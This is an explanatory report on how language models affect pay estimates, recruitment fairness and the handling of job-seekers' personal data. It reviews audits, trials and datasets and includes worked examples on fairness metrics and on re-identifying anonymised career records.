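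A university can also be a proxy. In the ChatGPT study, the two oldest versions recommended lower salaries for graduates of most of the historically Black colleges tested and all three of the tribal colleges, which serve Native Americans. One version recommended $4,701 less for a graduate of Salish Kootenai College, a tribal college, than when the prompt named no university. GPT-4 recommended only $288 less. Employers may lawfully consider where someone studied, but the models assessed universities poorly. GPT-4o, for example, recommended $2,191 more for graduates of Hogwarts, the fictional school of magic in the Harry Potter novels.

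Past pay is a third route for discrimination. A model trained on real salaries to predict pay also learns any discrimination in them, even if every record is accurate. A more accurate model reproduces that discrimination more faithfully. This is the obvious explanation for the gaps in estimates from general-purpose chatbots, which learn from text about an unequal labour market. However, Born and colleagues note that their design cannot show whether the gap came from the original training data, later training or the way the models generate answers.

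Discrimination in job advertisements can affect both the inputs and the pay figures. Many countries ban advertisements that ask for a man or a woman, but elsewhere they are common. El-Haj reproduces Arabic advertisements for secretaries "of good appearance" and others that ask for an unmarried woman, a woman who does not wear a veil, or someone of a certain age.

*Gender Beauty Premia in Wage Offers* (Perroni, Scharf and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly 40,000 Vietnamese job advertisements, each aimed at either men or women, and matched similar vacancies with and without a demand for good looks. The demand was associated with about five percentage points more pay in advertisements for women, but with no difference in those for men. The researchers attribute this mainly to attitudes about gender roles, and less to any effect of looks on job performance.

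A model trained on these advertisements could learn to add about half a million dong to an estimate of 10 million when an employer wants an attractive woman, and the higher estimate would accurately predict advertised pay. Deleting the demand from the text would not fully solve the problem. Pham Dinh and colleagues gave their models no job descriptions when estimating pay, so a demand in the description could not directly affect an estimate. But the salaries the models learned from could still reflect the employer's preference.

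Employers more often state a preference for men or for women when the job needs less education and pays less, according to VoxChina's *Gender-Targeted Job Ads*, which summarises studies of four online job boards. A model could therefore treat the mention of either sex in an advertisement as a sign of low pay and lower its estimate.

Subtler wording can influence models too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the language of job postings in simulated recruitment and job searches, using models with freely available weights. Assertive or caring vocabulary reliably triggered gender bias. Inclusive language led some models to favour candidates who were not white, and language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. Similar wording might affect pay estimates, but the experiments do not establish that.

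### Why a model cannot pass both tests

Suppose men earn 100 and women earn 90 for the same work, and half the workers are women. The table compares three possible models.

| Model | Estimate for men | Estimate for women | Average error for men | Average error for women | Change when only the sex changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts actual pay | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ignores sex | 95 | 95 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
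| Gives everyone the men's rate | 100 | 100 | 0 | +10 | 0 |

The first model fails the counterfactual test but passes the group error test, because its estimates are exactly right for both groups. The second model underestimates men's pay and overestimates women's, so it fails the group error test, although it passes the counterfactual test.

Better technology cannot remove the conflict between the two tests. To pass the counterfactual test, a model must give men and women the same estimate, *c*. If men earn 100 on average and women earn 90 for the same work, the model's average error is *c* − 100 for men and *c* − 90 for women, a difference of 10 whatever the value of *c*. A model can pass both tests only if men and women earn the same for the same work.

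The choice therefore depends on the purpose. Statistics should describe pay as it is, so the first model suits them. If an office knows the pay of half the workers and fills in the rest with the second model's estimates, men's average becomes 97.5 and women's 92.5. The published pay gap is then 5 instead of 10, because the second model gives men and women the same estimate.

Pay estimates used for advice or offers should pass the counterfactual test. If a woman asks how much to request and is told 90, she is being advised to accept the underpayment. Laws on equal pay for equal work also support applying the test to employers' offers. But the second model's estimate of 95 is poor advice, because it is 5 less than men earn for the same work and would lead them to ask for less than they now get. The third model's estimate of 100 is better, though that model fails the group error test by the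 same margin as the second.

Asking for 100 may be unrealistic. Geiger and colleagues note that women often face discrimination when they bargain hard, which is one reason many bargain less. A woman might reasonably ask for 95 to avoid a conflict. An adviser can explain that risk and let her decide, but she loses that choice if a model lowers the number without telling her.

A model can also reproduce part of the pay gap when sex is left out of the data. Suppose half of the women and a tenth of the men in the example have taken a career break, which has no effect of its own on pay. Five in six people with a break are women, so the average pay of this group is 91.7, compared with 96.4 for people without a break. A model given data on career breaks but not sex will estimate these two figures. Its average estimate is then 94.0 for women and 96.0 for men, so about a fifth of the original gap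 remains. A simple counterfactual test that changes "woman" to "man" in the input would miss this problem, because the estimate would stay the same.

Testing for pay discrimination means comparing pay for the same work, and the result can depend on what counts as the same work. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) compared the posted wages of the jobs that models recommended for women and for men. With Llama-3.1, the jobs recommended for women paid less overall but more within the same occupation and state. The difference disappeared when the comparison also accounted for whether jobs were full-time, part-time or internships. The same recommendations would therefore suggest bias against women in the first comparison and bias in their favour in the second.

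### From an estimate to an offer

A figure from a chatbot matters most if a job seeker uses it as their opening request, because the first number in a negotiation tends to shift the final one towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Born and colleagues cite decades of evidence that expectations formed before a negotiation influence its outcome, but they did not test whether job seekers follow a model's advice or earn less as a result.

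The possible cost depends heavily on that missing evidence. A woman who ignored the advice would lose nothing. If she followed it, and each extra dollar in the request added 50 cents to her starting salary, with pay then rising by 3% a year, the smallest gap in their second study ($1,594) would cost her about $9,100 over ten years, and the largest ($15,915) about $91,000.

A model could recommend $2,000 less to women than to men and still raise what a particular woman requests, if she would have asked for even less without it. OpenAI argues that a lack of pay information itself widens inequality, because finding out what other jobs pay takes time and money that not everyone has. The company has an interest in this argument, but the economics behind it is standard. Measuring whether chatbots raise women's pay requests would require comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't,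 which none of these audits did.

Job seekers are badly placed to notice a problem with the advice they receive. Born and colleagues point out that an employer usually has the data to compare its offers to men and women, while a job seeker cannot see what the model would have told someone else. Without that comparison, a recommendation to ask for flexible hours looks sensible.

An employer can also use personal data to set pay individually. The model then estimates the lowest offer a candidate is likely to accept, rather than what the job pays. Useful clues would include previous pay, time out of work and a lack of other offers. Suppose two candidates would do equally good work in a job that normally pays 100. If the model estimates that one of them would probably accept 88, the employer can offer that candidate 90 and save 10.

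Such a system could disadvantage women without using their sex. If women earned less in their last jobs, offers based on previous pay would carry the difference into the next one. It would also penalise anyone who urgently needs work, which is unfair even where no protected characteristic is involved. Critics have made this charge against ride-hailing platforms, whose apps can set pay trip by trip. The audits above cannot confirm or refute it, because their models estimated a salary or recommended a figure to request, and none predicted the lowest pay a person would accept.

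### When offers become training data

When employers use a model's pay estimates to set offers, those offers later appear in advertisements, payroll records and pay surveys, which developers can use to train the next model. Critics of automated pay-setting fear that this loop will make discrimination permanent. A simple calculation shows when that fear is justified.

Suppose that a pay gap of 10 would shrink by a fifth each year without any model, leaving 3.3 after five years. If half of employers instead follow a model that reproduces last year's gap because it was trained on last year's pay, and the other half still cut the gap by a fifth, the overall gap shrinks by only a tenth a year and is 5.9 after five years. The gap shrinks more slowly because of the model, but it would grow only if the model exaggerated last year's gap by more than a fifth.

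The same loop can also narrow the gap. If the model gave equal pay estimates for men and women, and half of employers followed them, the gap would fall from 10 to 1.6 in two years, compared with 6.4 without the model. The developer's choice of target therefore matters more than the loop.

These numbers are illustrative, and no study cited here has followed a model's estimates through real offers and into a later model. However, model estimates are already available as training data, because El-Haj's public collection of Arabic advertisements includes salaries estimated by GPT-4. El-Haj discloses these estimates, so a careful developer can leave them out. An employer who copies a chatbot's figure into an advertisement has no reason to disclose its source, and a later model trained on that advertisement will treat the figure as an ordinary market salary.

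## Do language models make recruitment fairer or less fair?

Whether language models make recruitment fairer depends on what they do and what they replace. When researchers change only the name on a CV, most recent models treat applicants almost equally or slightly favour women and Black applicants. American employers, by contrast, have favoured white applicants. But on Denmark's largest job portal, a model's lists of candidates under-represented women more than recruiters' own choices did. Applicants benefited most clearly in a trial where a model conducted the interviews but people still decided whom to hire.

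### From occupation codes to a ranked list

Many job portals match people to vacancies by occupation code. *Enhancing Job Posting Classification with Multilingual Embeddings and Large Language Models* (Kavas, Serra-Vidal and Wanner) describes how a system assigns an ESCO occupation to both the vacancy and the job seeker's profile, which match if they share the occupation and the skills ESCO lists for it. The portal can turn the match into a score and show recruiters the highest-scoring candidates.

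Suppose a portal gives candidates 50 points for a matching occupation and up to 50 more for the share of required skills they have. The building firm in Columbus wants an accountant (2411). One candidate has every required skill, but she wrote on her CV that she "did the books and the tax returns" for a haulage company, so the model codes her as a bookkeeping clerk (4311). She scores 50, while an accountant with only a fifth of the skills scores 60. If the recruiter sees only the top 100 names and at least 100 accountants score above 50, she will be left out without anyone having rejected her, and she won't find out why she never heard from the firm.

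A match only requires the two codes to agree, even if both are wrong. If the model had also coded the vacancy as bookkeeping, she would be near the top of the list and the accountants would be missing.

Using broader codes would prevent some of these failures. Achananuparp and Lim (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification*, tested how well seven models could recall the O\*NET list. Accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower for eight-digit codes than for two-digit ones, other things being equal. But broad codes group accountants with many other business professionals, and wouldn't help the candidate in the example, whose two possible codes differ even in the first digit.

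Some portals no longer need codes for this step. The Danish portal, Jobindex, uses a model that reads the advertisement and the CV together and predicts how well they match. This avoids coding errors, but it also leaves candidates without a code they could check and correct. Either kind of system could disadvantage groups who describe their work in ways that models misread, as migrants with foreign job titles might. The audits described below change names, so they would not detect this.

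### Trials of job recommendations

*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports the largest trial of automated matching, which randomly assigned 1.9 million users of the Swedish public employment service's job board to see either a personal list of vacancies or the usual website. The system recommended jobs that people with similar clicks had viewed, and was not a language model.

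Employment over the next six months was about 0.7% higher among users who saw the lists. If 600 of every 1,000 users would have had a job anyway, that means about four more in work. This is a small gain per person, but a large one for a cheap addition to a website. The effect of a recommendation on getting the recommended job was twice as large for young people, unemployed people and those with little education. The researchers found no sign of large losses for other job seekers or employers. This matters because a list that only moved jobs from one applicant to another would have no overall benefit.

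In *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) studied over 1,250 job seekers in a smaller trial. Both kinds of recommendation tended to help people find work, but those based on skill profiles were particularly effective for people who had little experience or whose previous job had suited them badly. A system that relies on the occupation code of someone's last job would keep offering them the same kind of work.

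French trials show that recommendations do not help everyone. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues tested a website with search tips and suggested occupations in an experiment covering 212,277 people. The website had only modest effects on how its users searched. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) found that suggesting new occupations mainly helped people who had been dividing their attention badly between occupations. A large group of pessimistic job seekers benefited instead from encouragement to search harder and to apply for better-paid jobs in the occupations they already had in mind, which improved their chances of finding work.

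The criterion used to rank jobs also affects fairness. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a list should combine how much a person would gain from a job with their chance of getting it. For example, a job worth 100 to someone with a 5% chance has an expected gain of 5, while a job worth 40 with a 30% chance has an expected gain of 12. In two randomised experiments with the French employment service, lists that combined the two did better than lists based on only one. However, if employers have rarely hired women as roofers, a model that learns the chance of being hired from past hiring will rank roofing jobs lower for a woman who wants one.

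### Trials of AI-led interviews

The best evidence on interviews comes from a recruitment firm in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The voice agent used a language model to ask questions and follow up on the answers. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

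Applicants whom the AI interviewed received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for the others. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel report no fall in new hires' productivity. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

Applicants found the AI interviewer less natural than a human one but were about as likely to recommend the firm to a friend. In a survey, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human. This is the trial's most direct evidence on fairness, although it measures applicants' perceptions, not how the firm treated them. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human.

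The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical faults affected 7% of interviews. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. A month is a short time to judge a hire, and the results may not carry over to senior jobs. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the firm after the study.

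Applicants were much more likely to drop out when asked to do a recorded interview, in which they answer questions on a platform with no interviewer present. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real technology jobs in the US and randomly assigned over 3,000 applicants to different kinds of interview. About 85% continued with no interview, 68% with a live online interview and only 40% with a recorded one. The live group had 94 people, so its figure is imprecise, but the fall for recorded interviews is far too large to be chance. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

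The scoring of those interviews had the opposite effect. A commercial AI tool gave women, and ethnic groups that are under-represented in technology, higher scores than professional recruiters did. Shortlists based on its scores contained over 10 percentage points more women. The tool's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' careers a year later. Career success is an imperfect measure, since it depends partly on other employers, who may discriminate too. However, the recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced their scores for later ones.

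An employer that adopts both technologies could therefore lose women at the interview stage and offset some of that loss in the scoring. The trial does not show that the two effects cancel out, and higher scores can help only the women who stay in the process.

Low completion affects other systems as well. *Better Together* (2025) tested AI-led interviews for real vacancies. In its first experiment, about one in four applicants (1,108 of 4,323) completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Applicants who complete it may be more interested in the job, but they may also have more free time or fewer applications to write.

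### Audits that change the name on a CV

Audits of employers provide a baseline for judging whether language models make recruitment fairer. In these audits, researchers send employers invented CVs that are alike except for the name and count the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites an American experiment from 2004 in which white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. In a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, the gap in callback rates was 1.6 percentage points.

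Gao and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 14 models. Each model read 24,024 pairs of profiles for entry-level American jobs, identical except for the name, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. They ran a similar test for sex bias on 13 of the models. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | White rate minus Black rate (percentage points) | Male rate minus female rate (percentage points) |
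|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 percentage points, and none significantly favoured white candidates.

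Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias and have since come closer to neutral. This is plausible, but the claim that older models favoured white men is based on one model from 2023. The models also had to answer in one word without reasoning first, a restriction employers need not impose. The researchers point out that a preference for Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment.

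Other audits agree more about women than about race. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a Japanese study, cites an evaluation of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. A large experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, also found higher scores for women. But Black men scored lower than other applicants with comparable qualifications, according to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026). An audit that compared only women with men, or only Black with white applicants, could miss this difference.

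A model can also treat applicants inconsistently without favouring any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of invented CVs. Each CV appeared under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and sex. Three sentences of each summary described the applicant's experience, and a fourth explained how it fitted the job. Two models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10.

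Some racial groups consistently scored higher when the judges read the CVs themselves. Those differences almost disappeared when the judges read only the fourth sentence, but the same CV became more likely to get very different scores under different names. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of CVs whose highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points rose from 5.4% to 14.0%. Comparing group averages would not reveal this variation, which could cause an applicant to miss an interview because of the name on the CV.

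Much of this instability is unrelated to names. In 72 to 88% of the cases where changing the name sharply altered the wording, running the model again with the same name also altered it sharply. When the judges read the whole summary, large disagreements were about as rare as when they read the full CV. The main risk is therefore to applicants whose assessors rely on a model's verdict without seeing the facts behind it.

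### Why the audits disagree

Small changes to the prompt can reverse a result. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write over two million emails telling applicants the outcome of their applications, without stating whether they had been accepted. The gap in acceptance rates between the most and least successful groups was between 1.6 and 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and Hispanic men generally did worst. With no information about qualifications, one model, Mistral-7B, accepted 77.3% of white women and 76.5% of white men. When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", the model accepted 42.9% of white women and 52.8% of white men.

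The wording of the vacancy also matters. The Japanese study cites research in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT reproduced this emphasis when it assessed candidates. A model that favours women when an advertisement is neutrally worded may not favour them when it asks for a "dominant technical leader".

Measured bias also depends on the task. The models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested favoured women in hiring but mostly not in pay. Geiger and colleagues cite two audits that used different CV-screening tasks on the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

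Some apparent bias comes from the test itself. A model choosing between two equally good CVs may tend to pick the one it reads first, so if women's CVs come first more often, it will seem to favour women. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit in which ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects the researchers were trying to measure. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that a standard forced-choice test of 41,717 comparisons selected one group at only 0.39 times the rate of another because of the format and order of the answers rather than real bias.

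Most of these audits also use American names. Evidence from India is mixed. One study cited in *Can AI Judge You?* found that models shortlisted more applicants with names from dominant castes, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect. An employer cannot assume a model that passes an American audit will treat Indian applicants equally.

### What a selection-rate ratio shows

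Auditors often summarise a hiring process by dividing one group's selection rate by another's. If an employer selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio is 20 / 30 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign that the process may disadvantage the group with the lower rate.

The ratio does not show why women were selected at a lower rate. Suppose that 90 of the men and 60 of the women have the accounting licence that the job requires, and that the employer selects 60 of those men and 40 of those women, which is two thirds of the qualified people in each group. The ratio would also be 0.67 if 90 women had the licence and the employer had passed over 50 of them.

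The ratio is unreliable when the numbers are small. Selecting 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women also gives 0.67, but if one of those places had gone to a woman instead of a man, the ratio would be 1. When selection rates are high, the ratio can look acceptable despite a large gap in rejection rates. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a first screening, the ratio is 0.92, but the system rejects women at five times the rate of men.

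A ratio can also look good when a subgroup is treated badly. Suppose there are 100 younger and 100 older applicants of each sex, and the employer selects 25 younger men, 25 older men, 40 younger women and 10 older women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 25%, so the ratio is 1, but older women have a selection rate of only 10%, the lowest of the four groups.

Small gaps also compound across a hiring process. If women pass each of six stages at 0.96 times the men's rate, each stage easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, with a ratio of 0.96⁶, or about 0.78.

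Measured fairness can depend heavily on which candidates an employer or vendor includes and how it defines success. *Responsible AI*, a published audit from the recruitment software company Eightfold AI, reports a gender ratio of 0.962, meaning men succeeded slightly less often than women. The audit covers 23.8 million assessments but excludes 75 million candidate records, about three quarters of the total. It also counts any candidate who scores at or above the median as successful. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could get a very different ratio from the same scores.

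### Do recruiters correct a model's suggestions?

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares a model's lists of candidates with recruiters' choices in 58,765 searches at Jobindex. For each job, the model suggests 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can use the list or search for themselves, and they then contact about 23 people on average. The table shows how likely women were to be selected compared with men, where 1 means equally likely.

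| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The model alone (its top suggestions) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the model's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters choosing from the model's list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, searching further on their own | 0.876 |
| The last two combined | 0.854 |

Recruiters therefore corrected much of the model's imbalance, and those who used its list made a slightly more balanced selection than those who did not. The correction may not have been deliberate, because the search results hide names, photographs and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned its bias from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

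The advantage of combining the two is less certain than the model's shortfall. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. For the jobs where they used it, the model's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, which implies about 0.68 for the rest. The first group of jobs may have been easier to fill with a balanced list, which could explain part of the difference between 0.854 and 0.813. The ratios also compare all women and men in the CV database, not only those qualified for each job. Kaya works for Jobindex.

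In other settings, people follow a biased model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites an experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, which concluded that biased recommendations from language models change people's hiring decisions. Kaya and Bogers cite another in which recruiters relied too much on a better AI tool, so experienced recruiters did better with a worse one. The Danish recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per job and were responsible for the final list, whereas a manager with ten minutes and a list of five names has much less opportunity to notice who is missing.

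Recruiters can also be unfair without a model. Jobindex's recruiters contacted women less often than men even when they worked without the model, and Kaya and Bogers cite evidence from another recruitment platform that people from immigrant and minority backgrounds receive 4 to 19% fewer messages. The ranking of candidates can add to such gaps. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, an outside audit, found too few people from minority groups near the top of the results for many searches, and suggests that the platform may not always be able to eliminate the problem.

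A randomised trial now under way should give a clearer answer. Researchers are giving advisers at the French employment service AI-generated suggestions for shortlists in some local markets and firms but not others, according to J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market*. They will measure whether the suggestions rank women or people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods too low, and whether hiring improves. Until such results arrive, the case for letting a model decide alone is weak. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 representative works on recruitment systems and found none showing that a system could safely make final hiring decisions.

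### What job seekers regard as fair

Job seekers complain about much more than unequal selection rates. He, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, collected 216,441 posts from r/jobs, a large online forum, and analysed those about fairness. They found four broad concerns: discrimination based on personal traits, including some that the law does not protect; bias in how people interact during hiring; misreading of qualifications; and the imbalance of power between employers and applicants. People who post on a forum are not typical of all job seekers, but their complaints include problems that an audit based on changing applicants' names would miss. For example, a system that codes an accountant as a bookkeeper has misread her qualifications, even if it makes the same mistake for men.

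Findings are mixed on whether people consider automated hiring fairer than human hiring. In a study cited by He and colleagues, applicants thought an algorithmic process less fair even when it decided in their favour, partly because they doubted that it could recognise what was distinctive about them. Kaya and Bogers cite one study in which people considered AI fairer than human decision-makers and another in which applicants considered it less fair.

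The type of system may explain some of this disagreement. In the Philippine trial, most applicants chose the AI interviewer, which held a conversation with them, and they knew that a person would make the decision. Avery and colleagues asked over 600 people interested in their technology jobs about recorded interviews. Respondents thought them less fair than live interviews and expected more competition, because an employer can easily invite any number of applicants to record their answers.

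## How is personal data used and misused?

A CV without a name can still identify its owner, because few people share the same sequence of jobs and dates, and language models have made it easy to search for a match. Job advertisements contain far less personal data, but some include recruiters' names and phone numbers. A well-known 2025 leak from an AI hiring system at McDonald's resulted from basic security failures, a guessable password and a missing access check.

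### From a web page to a public dataset

Suppose the building firm in Columbus ends its advertisement with "Send your CV to Dana Ruiz on 614-555-0142". The name and number are personal data, but a model doesn't need them to choose an occupation code or estimate the pay. In *De-identification of Privacy-related Entities in Job Postings*, Jensen, Zhang and Plank collected advertisements from the programmers' site Stack Overflow to help develop programs that find such details.

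A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, copies the advertisement. A language model sorts the text into fields, and a developer publishes the result for others to download. The published data leaves out a name in a separate contact box if the developer has no field for it, but includes a phone number in the middle of the job description if the developer keeps the description. Ruiz can take the advertisement down once the firm has hired someone, but she can't delete the copies and probably doesn't know they exist.

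Pham Dinh and colleagues address these risks in the ethics statement for VietJobs. They collected only public job advertisements from TopCV, not CVs or user profiles. They also make three claims, each of which establishes less than it seems to: that the dataset contains no personally identifiable information, that the site's robots.txt file does not prohibit scraping, and that an ethics board approved the study.

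The team did not need a login because the pages were public, but a recruiter named on one of them had not necessarily agreed to appear in a research dataset. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that its owner asks crawlers to avoid. Leaving a page off that list does not amount to consent from the site, whose terms of use may be stricter, let alone from recruiters, who do not write the file.

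Leaving out CVs and profiles removes most of the personal data on a recruitment site. But Pham Dinh and colleagues describe no search for names, phone numbers or email addresses in the advertisements they kept, so the statement that the advertisements contain none is an assumption.

The team collected the advertisements in July 2025, but the ethical approval covers October to December. The board may have considered only the later analysis, but its decision does not show that anyone reviewed the collection beforehand. An ethics board judges whether a study exposes people to undue risk. It cannot consent on their behalf, and its approval does not exempt the study from data protection law.

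Vietnamese law has also changed since the data was collected. A 2023 government decree was in force in July 2025, and a full Law on Personal Data Protection has applied since 1 January 2026. The law covers information that identifies a person or helps to identify them, which would include a recruiter's name and mobile number. Using such information usually requires consent. Employers must also delete the data of candidates they do not hire, unless the candidate agrees otherwise. Anyone who distributes VietJobs today therefore needs to know whether it contains personal data, which they cannot determine from the ethics statement alone.

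### When the text goes to an outside model

Pham Dinh and colleagues sent the web pages to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so any phone number on a page reached an outside company before the team could remove it. Cleaning the dataset afterwards would not undo that disclosure. Vietnamese law treats processing on a foreign platform as a transfer abroad, and the sender must generally file an impact assessment. Whether this rule applied to VietJobs depends on what personal data the pages contained.

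The risk is greater with CVs, because an employer that sends one to a model provider passes on a name, an address and a full work history. The provider may keep the text for a time to detect abuse, and may process it in another country. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, allows employers to use such a provider under a contract that lets the provider process the data only on the employer's instructions. A recruiter who pastes the same CV into a personal chatbot account usually has no such contract, and the provider may use the text to train later models.

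Running a model in-house avoids transferring personal data to an outside provider. Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026) had to do this for *JobHop v2* because their agreement with VDAB, the public employment service of Flanders in Belgium, barred them from sending CVs to any outside service. They used an open model on a single workstation with two powerful graphics cards to process about 400,000 CVs. Its accuracy came within 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points of the agreement between human annotators, so the in-house model still gave good results.

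### Careers released without names

JobHop is a public dataset of careers drawn from those CVs. Before giving the CVs to the researchers, VDAB masked names, addresses and uncommon words, since a rare word such as a small firm's name can identify someone. The researchers then removed locations and replaced exact dates with quarters of a year. The current version has 355,315 careers, with nearly two million jobs and each person's level of education.

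Masked CVs can still contain personal details. Johary and colleagues illustrate their input with an invented CV that omits the name but keeps the Ghent postcode, Belgian nationality, birth year and one employer's name. The researchers could see such details, although the public version omits locations.

Johary, Mara and colleagues (2025), in *JobHop*, call the CVs in the dataset "anonymized", while the 2026 paper on the same dataset calls them "pseudonymized". The difference matters legally because the GDPR applies to pseudonymised data, which someone with additional information can link back to a person, but not to anonymous information. The 2025 paper also describes the public data as highly aggregated and promises "complete privacy", although the dataset contains individual careers rather than totals.

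Drushchak and Romanyshyn (2024), in *Introducing the Djinni Recruitment Dataset*, released about 230,000 candidate profiles from Djinni, a Ukrainian job site for technology workers. The site allows only anonymous profiles and tries to stop people from posting identifying details. The researchers still searched for phone numbers, email addresses, social media links and similar details, and removed the fewer than 0.2% of profiles that contained them.

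A second search, for names and protected characteristics, found much more. Nearly 4% of the profiles, or about 9,000, contained a word from a dictionary of Ukrainian names. Some of the names may be other people's, and a first name alone seldom identifies anyone. About 650 profiles mentioned military status, which could be dangerous to reveal in a country at war. Drushchak and Romanyshyn conclude that such details need to be anonymised before further use, which leaves much of the anonymising to people who use the dataset.

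People gave VDAB and Djinni their details to find work, and neither research team describes asking them about publication. Djinni's users can have their data deleted by writing to the researchers, but they would first have to know that the dataset exists, and deletion would not remove copies that others have already downloaded. The dataset's licence allows commercial use, so a company could train a screening product on job seekers' profiles.

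For *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) invited workers and job seekers in Europe to donate anonymous CVs, giving them an information sheet and a consent form. They used the donations as a model for 1,730 artificial CVs without names or photographs. The campaign ran for almost a year and collected 1,211 CVs, about 0.3% of the number VDAB supplied. Donors were mostly Spanish speakers, and office and technology jobs were over-represented. Asking for consent made the collection smaller and less typical, but donors also volunteered their religion, disability and ethnic background. Researchers need this information to test for discrimination and could not properly have taken it from a job site.

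### How a career identifies a person

Suppose a public file holds 355,000 careers without names. Someone reads on LinkedIn that a former colleague was a shop assistant, became a bookkeeper in spring 2014 and became an accountant in autumn 2019. The table uses invented numbers to show how quickly these ordinary details narrow the search for the colleague's record.

| Detail added | Careers that still match |
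|---|---|
| None | 355,000 |
| Shop assistant, then bookkeeper, then accountant | 2,000 |
| Became a bookkeeper in the second quarter of 2014 (one of 40 possible quarters) | 50 |
| Became an accountant in the fourth quarter of 2019 (one of 25 possible quarters) | 2 |
| Has a bachelor's degree (as half do) | 1 |

The searcher already knew everything in the table. The harm comes from the rest of the record, which might include a year without work or a job the colleague left off LinkedIn.

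A single match doesn't prove that the record is the colleague's, because the colleague may not be in the file and the record may belong to a stranger with the same career. Coding errors also happen to protect people by making matches less reliable. On a hand-coded sample from the first JobHop dataset, the classifier chose the right detailed occupation in 72.6% of cases. If errors were independent, all three of the colleague's codes would be right only 38% of the time (0.726³). But a searcher who ran the LinkedIn profile through the same classifier would reproduce many of the same errors, so the match would still work.

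*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) reports this kind of match on real people, using student records without names from the online course provider edX. In these records, 333 students had failed at least one course and had a unique combination of certificates. The researchers paid $119.95 for a month's recruiter access to LinkedIn, searched by hand for people who listed the same certificates, and identified three of the students with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95%. They could then tell which courses these students had failed, information that few people would put on a profile.

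Skills can be as distinctive as certificates. According to *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023), a location and five skills are enough to single out one of LinkedIn's roughly 970 million users with 75% probability.

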